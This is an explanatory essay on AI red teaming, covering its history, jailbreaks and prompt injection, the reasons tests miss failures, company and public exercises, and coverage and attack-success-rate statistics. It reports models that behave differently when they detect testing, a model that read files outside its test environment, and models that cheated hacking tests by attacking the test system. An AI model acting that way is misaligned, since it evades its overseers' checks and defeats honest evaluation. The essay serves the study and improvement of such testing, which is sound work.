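# AI red teaming and the failures its own methods cannot find

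## What AI red teaming is and how a failure can escape it

AI red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system to learn how it fails. The attackers may be employees of the company that built the system, outside specialists, volunteers at a public event, or other AI systems. They write requests, upload files, keep a conversation going for an hour, and record what goes wrong, such as an insult, a leaked address, false legal advice, or instructions for something dangerous. The system under attack is called the target. Most targets today are language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text in reply) or products built around them.

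NIST, the US national standards agency, defines AI red teaming in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...", which would cover nearly any serious test. A 2023 US executive order, quoted at length in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), is a little narrower, specifying that dedicated teams usually do the work and that they use adversarial methods. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) surveyed industry cases and the research literature and found no settled account of what the activity includes. It concluded that offering red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", meaning precautions that look protective but protect little. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a policy research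 centre at Georgetown University, makes a similar complaint that people use the term for all testing of AI, when it names one phase of a longer process.

### From war games to language models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game of the early nineteenth-century Prussian army, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the idea to computing in the 1980s, when independent evaluators posed as attackers and looked for ways into classified systems. The term now has a fairly firm meaning in computer security: people with hacking skills try to gain unauthorised access to a particular target.

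Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018, which at first looked for ordinary security flaws and ways to fool classifiers. OpenAI began inviting outsiders to attack its models in 2022, with the image generator DALL-E 2. The practice spread quickly after ChatGPT came out that November, and within a year the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then.

Majumdar and colleagues think AI red teaming has lost part of the original purpose of red teaming. Military red teams, especially those the Pentagon set up after the attacks of September 2001, existed to challenge a plan and its assumptions, preferably before anyone carried it out. AI red teams mostly test a finished model. If they are right, this helps explain why testers miss some failures, because a team whose job is to attack the model has no particular reason to question the assumptions of its own exercise.

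### Why it is not a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Every model gets the same questions, so the scores are easy to compare. Red teamers instead choose each attempt based on the last reply. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count this freedom to adapt as a key advantage in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than a hundred experts. Drawing on experience at Microsoft, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) write in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that benchmarks measure "preexisting notions of harm". Benchmarks therefore don't help with harms that nobody has yet described.

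Because of this freedom, red teaming is what *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes as adversarial rather than representative of a population. If determined testers succeed in ten attempts out of a hundred, it does not follow that one customer in ten will meet the failure. Much red teaming aims for what *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) calls an "existence proof" rather than a rate. One transcript showing that a model can do something is enough to start work on a fix.

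In practice, red teaming and benchmarking overlap. CSET examined 23 tools for red teamers, and most of those that could run tests sent a prepared list of prompts through a prepared process, which is what a benchmark does.

### The working vocabulary

Suppose an online furniture shop wants to test its customer-service assistant. The assistant answers questions about deliveries, looks up orders, reads product pages and can issue small refunds.

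The testers start from a threat model, which is their set of assumptions about who might cause harm, what access they would use, in what setting and with what result. One threat model for the shop is that a customer with an ordinary account uses the chat window to talk the assistant into a refund the rules forbid, costing the shop money. The person in a threat model need not be hostile. Bullwinkel and colleagues also play ordinary users who run into a failure by accident, such as a customer who asks an honest question and gets the wrong deadline for returns. According to CSET, the threat model determines both which tests are allowed and what counts as harm.

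A harm taxonomy is the list of harm categories that the exercise tests. The shop's taxonomy might cover wrongful refunds, disclosure of another customer's address, rudeness, and unsafe advice about assembling a wardrobe. The judge, which decides whether a reply is a failure, can be an employee reading transcripts, a rule that searches them for refunds above a limit, or another language model. Teams often summarize the judge's decisions as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that led to a reply judged a failure.

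Two kinds of attack come up constantly. A jailbreak is a request worded to get round a model's safeguards. In a harmless example, the shop has told its assistant not to discuss rival shops, but a customer gets a frank comparison by asking for a short play about two salesmen. In a prompt injection, the attacker typically hides an instruction in material that the model reads while doing its job. For example, a product review might contain a line telling any AI reader to end its answers with the word "pineapple", which the assistant then does. The customer did nothing unusual and may be the victim. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which a scammer's email contains a hidden command for an assistant that summarises email to show the user a malicious link. Prompt injection works because language models often fail to separate instructions from the text they are supposed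 to be handling.

### Four ways a failure stays unseen

Suppose the shop's assistant sometimes grants refunds to people who are not entitled to them, but the testers finish their exercise and have found nothing. How could that happen?

The testers may have missed the fault by chance. Suppose it occurs at random in one refund conversation out of 2,000. If the testers hold 500 such conversations, the chance that they never see it is about 78 percent. With 5,000 conversations, that chance falls to about 8 percent. Spending more time and money on testing can therefore reduce this problem, up to a point.

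Testing can also miss a fault because it never produces the situation that triggers it. Perhaps the assistant goes wrong only when the customer paid partly with a gift card, and none of the testers' accounts has a gift-card order. The testers would then never see the fault, however long they talked to the assistant. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a similar real case, in which a model that accepts both text and images usually refused illegal requests sent as text but often complied when they were sent through an image. A team that tested only with text would have thought the model much safer. Similarly, testers who examine a model by itself can miss faults in its connection to other services, a gap that CSET (2025) reports from a workshop of people from universities, government and industry.

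A third possibility is that the test produces a failure but the judge misses it. For example, the assistant grants the wrongful refund as store credit, but the judge is a rule that looks for card payments, so the transcript is logged as a pass. Replacing the rule with a language model makes the judge better at recognizing meaning but introduces other errors. More than half of the tools in CSET's survey used AI judges, and their documentation did not discuss how reliable the scores were.

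Finally, the fault may not appear under test conditions. Even if the testers use gift cards and the judge knows about store credit, the assistant may behave perfectly because it is running on a copy of the shop with invented customers. The copy's dummy payment system might block improper refunds that the real one allows. Ahmad and colleagues caution that versions available before release may not fully match what the public will use. The model itself may also behave differently, since some models can detect that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

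Arithmetic shows why bad luck differs in kind from the other ways a failure can escape. Let *t* be the chance that a test conversation contains the triggering situation, *a* the chance that the fault then appears under test, and *j* the chance that the judge counts it. Each conversation reveals the fault with probability *q* = *t* × *a* × *j*, and if the conversations are independent, the chance of finding nothing in *n* of them is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is positive, however small, this chance shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. But if any factor is zero, *q* is zero and the chance of finding nothing stays at 1 however many conversations are run. A missing trigger, a judge that does not count the failure, and good behaviour confined to the test are therefore blind spots that more of the same testing cannot remove.

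The factors also multiply, so improving one doesn't help while another is zero. Suppose the shop notices that its test accounts lack gift cards and adds some. If the judge still ignores store credit, the next exercise will be as clean as the last, and the shop will probably conclude that gift cards were never a problem.

Real cases are less clear-cut than the zeros suggest. If one test order in a million happens to include a gift card, more testing would eventually find the fault, but nobody has the budget for it. One could also call "being live" just another trigger that the testers failed to produce. It still seems worth separating the cases because they need different repairs. A missing trigger needs wider inputs, an uncounted failure needs a better judge, and the last case needs a more faithful test environment, since better requests won't help while the surroundings reveal that it is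 a test. A blind spot therefore depends on both the target and how it is tested. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes a similar point about harm rates. The observed rate depends on the model, the procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling together, and changing any of the last four changes the rate even when the model stays the same.

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues warn that "the absence of identified risks does not imply that those risks are low", because bugs often evade detection, particularly when red teams have little access or few resources. They add that the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can all change the outcome. More rounds reduce the chance of missing a failure through bad luck, but the other factors affect which failures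 the testers could have seen at all. A clean result, meaning a test that ends with no failure observed, still has some value. Kaur argues that not seeing a failure is good evidence of its absence if the failure would be common where it existed, and that this evidence weakens as the harm gets rarer. But that reasoning assumes the failure could have appeared in the test and been counted as a failure.

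### Can testers find what nobody told them to look for?

Some practitioners think that skilled people with loose instructions can find new kinds of failure. The best-known example comes from OpenAI, whose testers found that GPT-4o's speech feature occasionally answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. OpenAI then built evaluations to detect any departure from the preset voice. Ahmad and colleagues cite this as a case of discovering a novel risk, and they say that exploratory testers often get open-ended instructions so that they can make such discoveries. In the furniture shop, a tester with this freedom might buy a gift card to see what happens, then stop at the store credit because it looks wrong. She would have both triggered the failure and recognised it. Bullwinkel and colleagues also hold that defining new categories of harm takes human judgment, and that specialised fields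 such as medicine need expert judges.

This evidence consists only of successes. No one can list the problems that open-ended testers missed, so we know from the GPT-4o case that such discoveries happen, but not how often. Other people's design choices also partly shaped the testing. Someone had given the testers a speech interface, and Ahmad and colleagues write that a company's internal staff generally make the first decisions about which areas to test.

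Others hope to find more failures by running more attacks. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), an account of a model that the company trained to attack its other models, argues that human exercises take too long to design and run, and cannot supply attacks in the volume and variety that developers need. An automated attacker could hold the shop's 5,000 conversations overnight, and with enough variety it might find the gift card by chance too. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a public platform where 1,674 users attacked language models across 30 challenges. Attackers who used automation on a challenge solved it 69.5 percent of the time, against 47.6 percent for those who worked by hand, although working by hand was sometimes much faster on challenges that called for creative reasoning.

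That large gap is weaker support than it looks. Users chose whether to automate, so those who did may have been more skilled or persistent, and anyone who mixed the two approaches was counted as automated. More importantly, the platform set each challenge's goal beforehand and could check it mechanically, so the figures measure how often people reach a failure that somebody has already specified. OpenAI's attacker also trains in scenarios that each specify what it may control and what counts as success. Running more attempts clearly helps when a failure was missed by bad luck, and it can help when the trigger was missing, if the variations happen to include it. It doesn't help when the judge doesn't check for the failure, so a judge that ignores store credit will still miss it after five thousand attempts. OpenAI intends to keep human and third-party testing alongside automated testing.

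The opposing view is that the design of the exercise limits what testers can find. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and 190 automated, and found instructions ranging from an open invitation to make the AI misbehave to a single named risk with its own list of subcategories. They conclude that "risk coverage is a design decision rather than a discovery", and that automation does not change this, because a person still writes the instructions. CSET makes a similar argument using the example of a bank that hires people to break into its vault. The bank gives them lockpicks if it is worried about burglars, or personnel files if it is worried about people who might talk their way in. Lockpicks don't help a tester persuade a clerk, and may expose the attempt, so the bank's choice of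 equipment determines much of what it will learn.

Stated without qualification, this view is hard to reconcile with the imitated voice. Counting "make it misbehave" as a design that allows for any failure would make the view true, but it would then rule nothing out. The view works better as a claim about degree, that the choices of whoever sets up an exercise strongly affect what it finds, and that neither skilled testers nor more testing fully makes up for a bad choice. People can test this version by holding the target and the attackers fixed and changing only the instructions, or by building a fault into a model without telling the testers and counting how many find it.

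## How exercises are run, by the accounts of those who run them

Most of what outsiders know about red teaming comes from the people who do it. The fullest company account is Microsoft's, by Bullwinkel and colleagues. By October 2024 the company's AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. The account divides the products into models, which customers usually reach through a cloud service, and systems, which are assistants, plug-ins and other applications with a model built in. In 2021 the team worked mostly on ordinary application security. As Microsoft put language models into more of its products, starting with Bing Chat in February 2023, the team increasingly looked for harmful content as well as security flaws.

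Bullwinkel and colleagues draw eight lessons from this work. Testers should understand what a system can do and where people will use it. Simple attacks often work as well as elaborate ones. Red teaming differs from benchmarking. Automation helps testers test more, but people remain essential. Harmful content is common and hard to measure. Language models worsen existing security problems and introduce new ones, and securing them is never finished. Few practitioners would dispute these lessons, and the case studies are more informative.

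Two interview studies quote red teamers without naming them. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) is based on interviews with 17 people in China, including company red teamers, contractors, university researchers and an outside expert on risk. More than half had done the work for less than a year. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 22 people who build or reuse collections of adversarial prompts. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. The researchers had invited 16 people from industry, but only three accepted. The two studies therefore cover Chinese workplaces and academic research, and much less of what red teams do at the large American AI companies. We know about those teams mainly from what the companies and their chosen testers publish.

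In all these accounts, an exercise follows roughly the same steps. Someone sets the scope and the threat model, recruits testers, and gives them access and instructions. The testers probe the target, someone judges and reports the results, and engineers repair what they can and test again. A choice at any step can hide a failure from everyone working on the later ones.

### Scope and threat model

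The furniture shop must first decide what its testers may attack, which affects the faults they can find. The target could be the language model alone, the finished assistant with its refund tool, or the whole service, including the payment system. In one of Microsoft's case studies, testers examined an application that used generative AI to process video and found that it relied on an outdated piece of ordinary video software. An attacker could upload a specially made file and reach private internal resources. The fault had nothing to do with the AI model, so a team told to test only the model would have missed it. The owners updated the software and cut it off from the network.

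Within the scope, the team chooses its threats. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from a harm that could happen in the world and working backwards to the ways someone could bring it about. Their scheme describes a threat in five parts:

- the system under test
- the actor, meaning the person whom the testers imitate
- the tactics, techniques and procedures, which run from the broad stages of an attack down to its exact steps
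- the weakness that makes the attack possible
- the impact

In the shop example, the actor might be a customer with an ordinary account, the weakness might be a tendency to believe customers' claims about what the shop owes them, and the impact might be the lost money.

In another case study the actors were users in distress, such as someone who had lost a loved one or who spoke of self-harm. The testers played these roles in a variety of conversations with a chatbot to learn whether its replies might do harm. A team that pictured only attackers would not have tried this. The scheme helps because it makes testers name a person and a consequence, but they can work backwards only from consequences that somebody has already imagined.

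Other organisations start from a list of words. Ren and colleagues interviewed an outside expert who received four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat any of them. At a social media company, four people divided a keyword list among themselves, and their discussions stayed within it. Such a test can be very thorough and still miss every harmful reply that avoids the listed words. When Ren and colleagues asked red teamers whom they were trying to protect, they gave vague answers, ranging from people who believe others easily to "only consumers" of the company's shopping platform.

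The developer may set part of the scope of an outside test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a universal jailbreak (a single method that works across many forbidden requests) for the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, it worked on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied for the test. Who wrote the queries hardly matters here because the attack succeeded, but a failed attack would have been evidence only about the kinds of misuse OpenAI had thought to include.

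### Who does the testing

Feffer and Sinha compared six early exercises, including those on Bing Chat and GPT-4 and the public event at DEF CON, and found three kinds of team: hand-picked experts, crowdworkers or visitors to an event, and language models. Experts generally had more time than crowds, and occasionally a version of the target without its safeguards. Crowds had less time and used an ordinary interface. In one exercise, testers with limited time kept returning to the same area of risk because harmful replies were easy to get there. Areas that take longer to attack may then go untested, even though the total number of successful attacks looks impressive.

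Inside companies, the work often falls to people with little standing. On one project that Ren and colleagues describe, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers on the "blue team", the side that defends the system. On another, the whole red team was four part-time interns. One company gradually assigned women to test AI-generated pornography, after men who disliked the task had moved or resigned. Managers thought women were less likely to quit, a reason that seems unrelated to skill at finding failures.

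Knowing the target well can also narrow the search. A red teamer told Ren and colleagues that people who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for faults along the same lines and become less creative. In a different exercise, a manager assumed the engineers had already fixed attacks documented online and told testers to leave them out, so the exercise could not show whether those attacks still worked.

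Some organisers recruit from the public instead. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three exercises that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran with government partners in late 2024. The exercises were meant to answer two criticisms of ordinary practice. One is that in-house teams cover too little, because they are too uniform, know too much beforehand or favour the developer's own categories of harm. The other is that the standard lists of harms are too general to use in a particular place.

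Anyone aged 18 or over who lived in the United States could enrol online for the American exercise, and 457 people did. They tested three language models in three scenarios, trying to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser get facts wrong or plan nonsensical trips, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers. The organisers then drew on the 30 highest scorers for an event at a security conference in October, where two teams attacked office software from four owners who had applied to have it tested. The teams worked through six categories of risk, and the organisers asked them whether the categories were useful for red teaming. The third exercise, with a Singapore government agency, looked for bias across nine countries and languages, partly online and partly in person.

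Asking testers to criticise the categories is unusual, and it restores a little of the habit of questioning the plan itself, which Majumdar and colleagues think AI red teams have lost. But even with open enrolment, the organisers still wrote the scenarios and chose the second team by score, which favours people who are good at reaching goals set by others. Kennedy and colleagues argue that recruiting from a whole country brings in knowledge of local norms that a company's staff may lack. This seems likely, but their paper doesn't compare the findings with those of an in-house team on the same target, so we can't tell from it how much a company would have missed.

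### Access and time

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the testers' access with unusual precision. SecureBio, which assesses AI models for biological risks, received OpenAI's new flagship model on 26 October 2026. It sent preliminary findings after four days, received updated versions of the model on 6 November, and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. The testers had several configurations of the model: some with full production safeguards, one without the classifiers (separate programs that screen for dangerous biological content), and one with no biological safeguards.

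Access to several configurations revealed a weakness that testers limited to the finished product would have missed. On a set of requests about evading biological screening, every version with production safeguards refused every request. With the classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused, although earlier OpenAI models had refused in the same condition. The classifiers had hidden that the model's own refusals, which should have been a second layer of protection, were largely missing.

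Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, used classifiers to screen each prompt and either refuse suspicious ones or pass them to an older, weaker model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that this prevented several independent organisations from fully evaluating the model, and that even professional testers could not easily tell which model had answered them. Some testers also withheld their private test prompts because Anthropic required users to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days.

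Other testers had worked on Fable 5 before its launch, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer restrictions for approved organisations. Quartz reports Anthropic's statement that the US government, AISI and other outside organisations spent thousands of hours on the two models without finding a universal jailbreak. Hours are a poor guide to how much the testing covered, because a hundred people repeating the same approach for ten hours each would also log a thousand hours. The result also doesn't rule out jailbreaks that work on only a few kinds of request.

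A tester given access to one model may not get access to the next. AISI tested Mythos 5, but Anthropic withheld the later Mythos 5.1 from the institute's pre-release testing, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports. Other outsiders did test Mythos 5.1.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with an earlier model in September, describes mostly automated attacks. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests without the public product's classifiers and other safeguards, and explains that the tests measure one layer of protection. It reports the number of attempts in these tests, but not the number of people or hours. An outside company, Gray Swan, tested the model's resistance to prompt injection, and OpenAI lists AISI and Apollo Research as outside evaluators of whether the model behaves as intended.

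### Instructions and probing

Testers then need instructions, and Feffer, Qian and colleagues have run experiments on the effect of those instructions. In the workplaces that Ren and colleagues describe, some of the most important instructions came informally and late. One contractor recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win. Eleven interviewees said that red teaming started only after developers had built the software, and four said that it sometimes came just before release, when any serious finding would cause delay.

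Another tester worked on weather-prediction software. His team got into the systems behind it and paused the sensors that supplied the AI with data. The managers had at first liked the team's invented weather disasters and thought of using them in promotion. When they understood how serious the flaw was, they angrily ordered the attacks to stop. "They want the blue team to win," he told the interviewers. A list of findings from such an exercise would be short and would not show that managers had stopped the attacks.

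How testers probe also limits what they can find. Of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' 22 interviewees, 19 worked with single-turn tests, in which the tester sends one prompt and someone judges the reply. Only three studied conversations of several turns. If the shop's assistant refuses a wrongful refund at first but grants it at the sixth request, single-turn tests cannot find the failure, however many are run. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite a finding by Singhania and others that certain models were 71 percent more vulnerable after five turns of conversation in English.

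Many researchers stay with single prompts, perhaps partly because 20 of the 22 think of red teaming as a search through possible prompts, in which a good method finds many different failures efficiently. Ten of them reused published collections, some because this makes the results easier to compare with earlier papers. But these collections reflect their makers' definitions of harm. One interviewee complained that a popular collection of more than 100 harmful actions mostly reworded the same few. Researchers who started afresh made their own choices about what to test. One team testing for prejudice gathered a list of social stigmas, then kept only those that seemed reasonable to its members and to people living in the United States.

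Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that their interviewees rarely asked who would use a model, or for what, and tended to assess risk for people in general. Yet several had met cases where the context mattered. One researcher could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law differed between his home country and the one where he worked. Another had asked a model in two languages whether long use of a mobile phone would harm his eyesight. In English it answered sarcastically and warned that damage was certain, and in Chinese it told him not to worry and to use the phone freely.

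Company practice looks broader, at least as companies describe it. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, and found that safety training in English carried over surprisingly well to the other languages, though Bullwinkel and colleagues leave open whether this holds for less widely used languages. To test an image generator for gender bias, they wrote prompts that mentioned people such as a secretary and a boss without giving their sex, ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. They had to repeat the prompts because a single picture of a female secretary is not a failure, and the bias shows only across many pictures.

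OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with simulated users who held long conversations about mental health, and it scored every reply rather than just the last. In its jailbreak tests, automated attackers could adapt over several turns, and the model passed a series of attempts only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI also included attackers that had not been used in training, to check that the model could resist unfamiliar ones. In OpenAI's internal tests of hidden instructions, the model resisted 99.79 percent of attacks. In Gray Swan's test, which drew on 1,810 attacks from public competitions, at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in an estimated 8.5 percent of cases, compared with 27.0 percent for the previous model. The two figures don't conflict, because the tests count success differently, but Gray Swan's is more relevant when an attacker can try again.

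### Deciding what counts

The interviews suggest that judging is difficult even with the transcript there to read. Sometimes a model refuses in its first sentence and complies in the third. Sometimes it answers a dangerous question with nonsense, and testers disagree about whether any answer is a failure or only a useful one. One interviewee removed 100 prompts about copyright from a well-known collection because he thought the labels were wrong.

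Eight of the 22 used human judgment somewhere in their evaluation, mostly without set criteria for choosing who judged. Others relied on language models or classifiers, since no one could read the millions of conversations that a large competition produces. One of them noticed that a model could score the same prompt differently on different occasions. None of the 22 had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science. Bullwinkel and colleagues find language models good enough at recognising hate speech or explicit sexual content, but leave specialised material to experts.

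Developers also judge reports from outside. Soon after the launch of Fable 5, someone claimed to have jailbroken it, and SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic disputed the claim. When Anthropic later redeployed the model, it published a detailed list of the harms its cybersecurity classifiers are and are not meant to prevent, with a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The list and scale are useful, but would have been more useful before the dispute. Until both sides share a threshold, an attacker can count a transcript as a jailbreak even if the company says the safeguards were never meant to stop that behaviour.

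Testers find some failures that their test plan did not cover. During external testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment. Anthropic disclosed the incident and rated its severity as low. The disclosure depended on the partner noticing the behavior, which a judge who looked only at the model's final answers could easily have missed.

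### What reaches the report

Organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only half of Feffer and Sinha's six cases. In one case, they released the full set of 38,961 attacks. Organisers usually disclosed what crowdworkers cost, but not what experts cost. They can have good reasons to withhold findings, particularly those that bear on national security, but without the unsuccessful attempts a reader can't tell whether a subject withstood testing or was never tested.

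Microsoft's report has the same limitation. Its five case studies come from more than 80 operations, and Bullwinkel and colleagues don't say how they chose the five, how long the operations lasted or how many found nothing. The case studies show that these weaknesses existed and that these methods found them, but not how often the methods fail.

The interviews fill some of this gap, because people told Ren and colleagues things that no company would put in a report. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the "second least" compliant on AI safety, to avoid the regulator's attention without spoiling the product for customers. Such admissions are fairly credible because they reflect badly on the speaker. But they come from a handful of people, so we can't tell from them how common the attitude is.

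Frank or anonymous accounts still leave out failures that the team never noticed. Testers can list the subjects they skipped and the tools they lacked, but not a trigger that never occurred to them or a failure that their judge passed. An honest report can therefore read the same whether or not the team had a serious blind spot. If Microsoft's testers had never thought of putting a request into an image, their report on that model would have sounded just as confident, with no sign that a finding was missing.

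OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card acknowledges in general terms that tests can miss failures. In one test, the model faced hacking challenges that it could hardly solve, and it could cheat by attacking the surrounding test system. The previous model made a substantial attack of this kind 55.4 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that the test covers only two planted services in unusually hard challenges, and that a zero rate doesn't show that the model would respect every boundary elsewhere. Six days after publication, OpenAI revised the card to stress that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. The warning is sound, but readers can't use it to find the particular failures that the tests left out.

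### Repair and retest

At Microsoft, the red team identifies problems and the product teams fix them. The company repeated this cycle several times for its Phi-3 language models because a fix can introduce new faults. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't expect the cycle to end. Their aim, borrowed from computer security, is to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain from it.

SecureBio's experience shows how quickly a finding can lead to a repair. After it reported that the model rarely refused without its classifiers, OpenAI supplied an updated version, which refused every request in the same test. Because the retest used the same requests, it can't show whether the repair is general or covers little beyond them. Testing new requests on the same subject would help to answer that.

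The same caution applies to regression testing, in which developers rerun old attacks to make sure that they still fail. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra and reports that the model refused 91.5 percent of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. Such comparisons can overstate the improvement. OpenAI explains in the system card that its fixed set of jailbreak prompts came from attackers instructed to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly on it. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had not supplied training data, which reduces the worry that the new model had simply learned the test.

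Sometimes no repair follows. The testers who paused the weather sensors had found a design flaw that the defenders had no means of fixing. Ren and colleagues think such findings meet resistance partly because the company has already spent its money by then. They recommend red teaming throughout development. In the furniture shop, it would be cheaper to learn during the design stage that the assistant should never control refunds.

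### The charge of "security theater" and the replies

In 2024, Feffer and Sinha argued that public descriptions of red teaming were too vague to support the reassurance people drew from them, though they granted that companies might do good work in private. Governments had by then begun to rely on red teaming in their plans for AI. The US executive order of 2023 mentioned it eight times but left open which risks an exercise should cover, who should take part and what should happen to the results. As a remedy, Feffer and Sinha offered organisers a bank of questions. Those for use before an exercise cover which version of the model is under test and what would count as success. Later questions cover the testers' resources, access and instructions, then who will see the report, who is responsible for repairs and how anyone will check that the repairs work.

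Practitioners have accepted much of this criticism. Bullwinkel and colleagues offer their experience partly as an answer to others' doubts about how well current red teaming works. They also reject the idea that technical work alone could guarantee safety, and ask how teams might standardise their reports. Kennedy and colleagues, citing Feffer and Sinha, agree that red teaming is not a complete solution and offer public exercises as a partial answer.

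Reports have improved since. OpenAI's 2026 card answers several questions from the question bank, such as which safeguards were switched off and how many attempts the attackers had, and SecureBio's dated account answers more. SecureBio's finding also led to a change in a model before release, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that red teaming is theater. The retailer that hoped to be second least compliant fits that charge fairly well. Control over the exercises has changed least. Companies still largely decide which outsiders may test a model before release and which versions they receive, so even a detailed report describes an exercise whose limits the developer helped to set.

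## How coverage is measured and what attack success rates compare

Red teams that publish numbers mostly report coverage, which is the share of some list that the testing reached, and attack success rate, which is how often the attacks worked. Both are fractions, and much of the trouble with them comes from the denominator.

### Coverage of what?

Suppose the furniture shop's testers hold 600 conversations with the assistant. They try to cause all four harms in the shop's taxonomy, always in English and through the chat window. They use three of the twelve approaches in their handbook: claiming to be a manager, telling a sad story, and repeating the request until the assistant complies. The shop serves customers in five languages, and material from outsiders can reach the assistant by four routes: chat, product reviews, delivery notes and photographs of damaged goods.

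| What the team counts | Reached | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Harm categories | 4 of 4 | 100% |
| Attack techniques | 3 of 12 | 25% |
| Routes into the product | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| Languages | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| Possible prompts | a vanishing fraction | about 0% |

The team could truthfully report full coverage. It could just as truthfully report 20 percent.

Nobody can test everything in the last row. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, calculate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10²⁵⁰ different texts of 50 tokens. Researchers who want to cover the space of prompts therefore divide it into regions, which are again a list that somebody drew up, and count the regions they cover.

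Published coverage figures vary as much as the shop's. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) places three well-known benchmarks on a grid with four rows for the attacker's goal and six columns for the kind of defence the attack gets round. Together the benchmarks fill at most 6 of the 24 cells, or 25 percent. The benchmark for harmful replies shares no cell with either of the two for agents (AI systems that use tools such as email). But coverage rises to about 80 percent if each cell is weighted by the number of attack types the paper lists in it, because the benchmarks test what researchers have studied most.

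Iyer and colleagues prefer the lower figure, arguing that a heavily studied threat is not necessarily a serious one. That seems right, but counting every cell equally is also a choice. One of the six filled cells, stealing information through instructions hidden in outside material, contains no attack types in their own taxonomy, yet it counts as much as a cell with 125.

Researchers also disagree about when a category counts as covered. Iyer and colleagues count a cell if a benchmark tests it. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts a category only if at least one attack in it produced a response that scored above a threshold for failure. Coverage is then the share of categories that pass this test. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026), which measures coverage over policy categories and sometimes languages,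 notes that a higher score can mean either a better red-teaming method or a less safe target.

If coverage counts only successful attacks, a test that finds no failures has zero coverage, however thorough it was. Counting attempted attacks is therefore more useful for judging such a result, although a single weak request is then enough to mark an item as covered.

### One attempt or a hundred

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) computes the attack success rate over all attempts, so 20 successes in 1,000 attempts give a rate of 2 percent. Many research papers instead compute the share of goals achieved. A goal might be to obtain one particular wrongful refund, and it counts as achieved if at least one of *k* attempts works. Researchers often write this rate as ASR@*k*.

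If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For *p* = 0.02 and *k* = 100, every attempt fails with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13. Allowing 100 attempts instead of one therefore raises the attack success rate from 2 percent to about 87 percent, with no change in the model's safety.

The number of attempts accounts for much of the gap between the two prompt-injection results for GPT-6 Astra. Gray Swan's 8.5 percent is the rate at which at least one of 15 attempts succeeded. If those attempts were independent and equally strong, each would have worked about 0.6 percent of the time, which is much closer to the 0.21 percent in OpenAI's own test.

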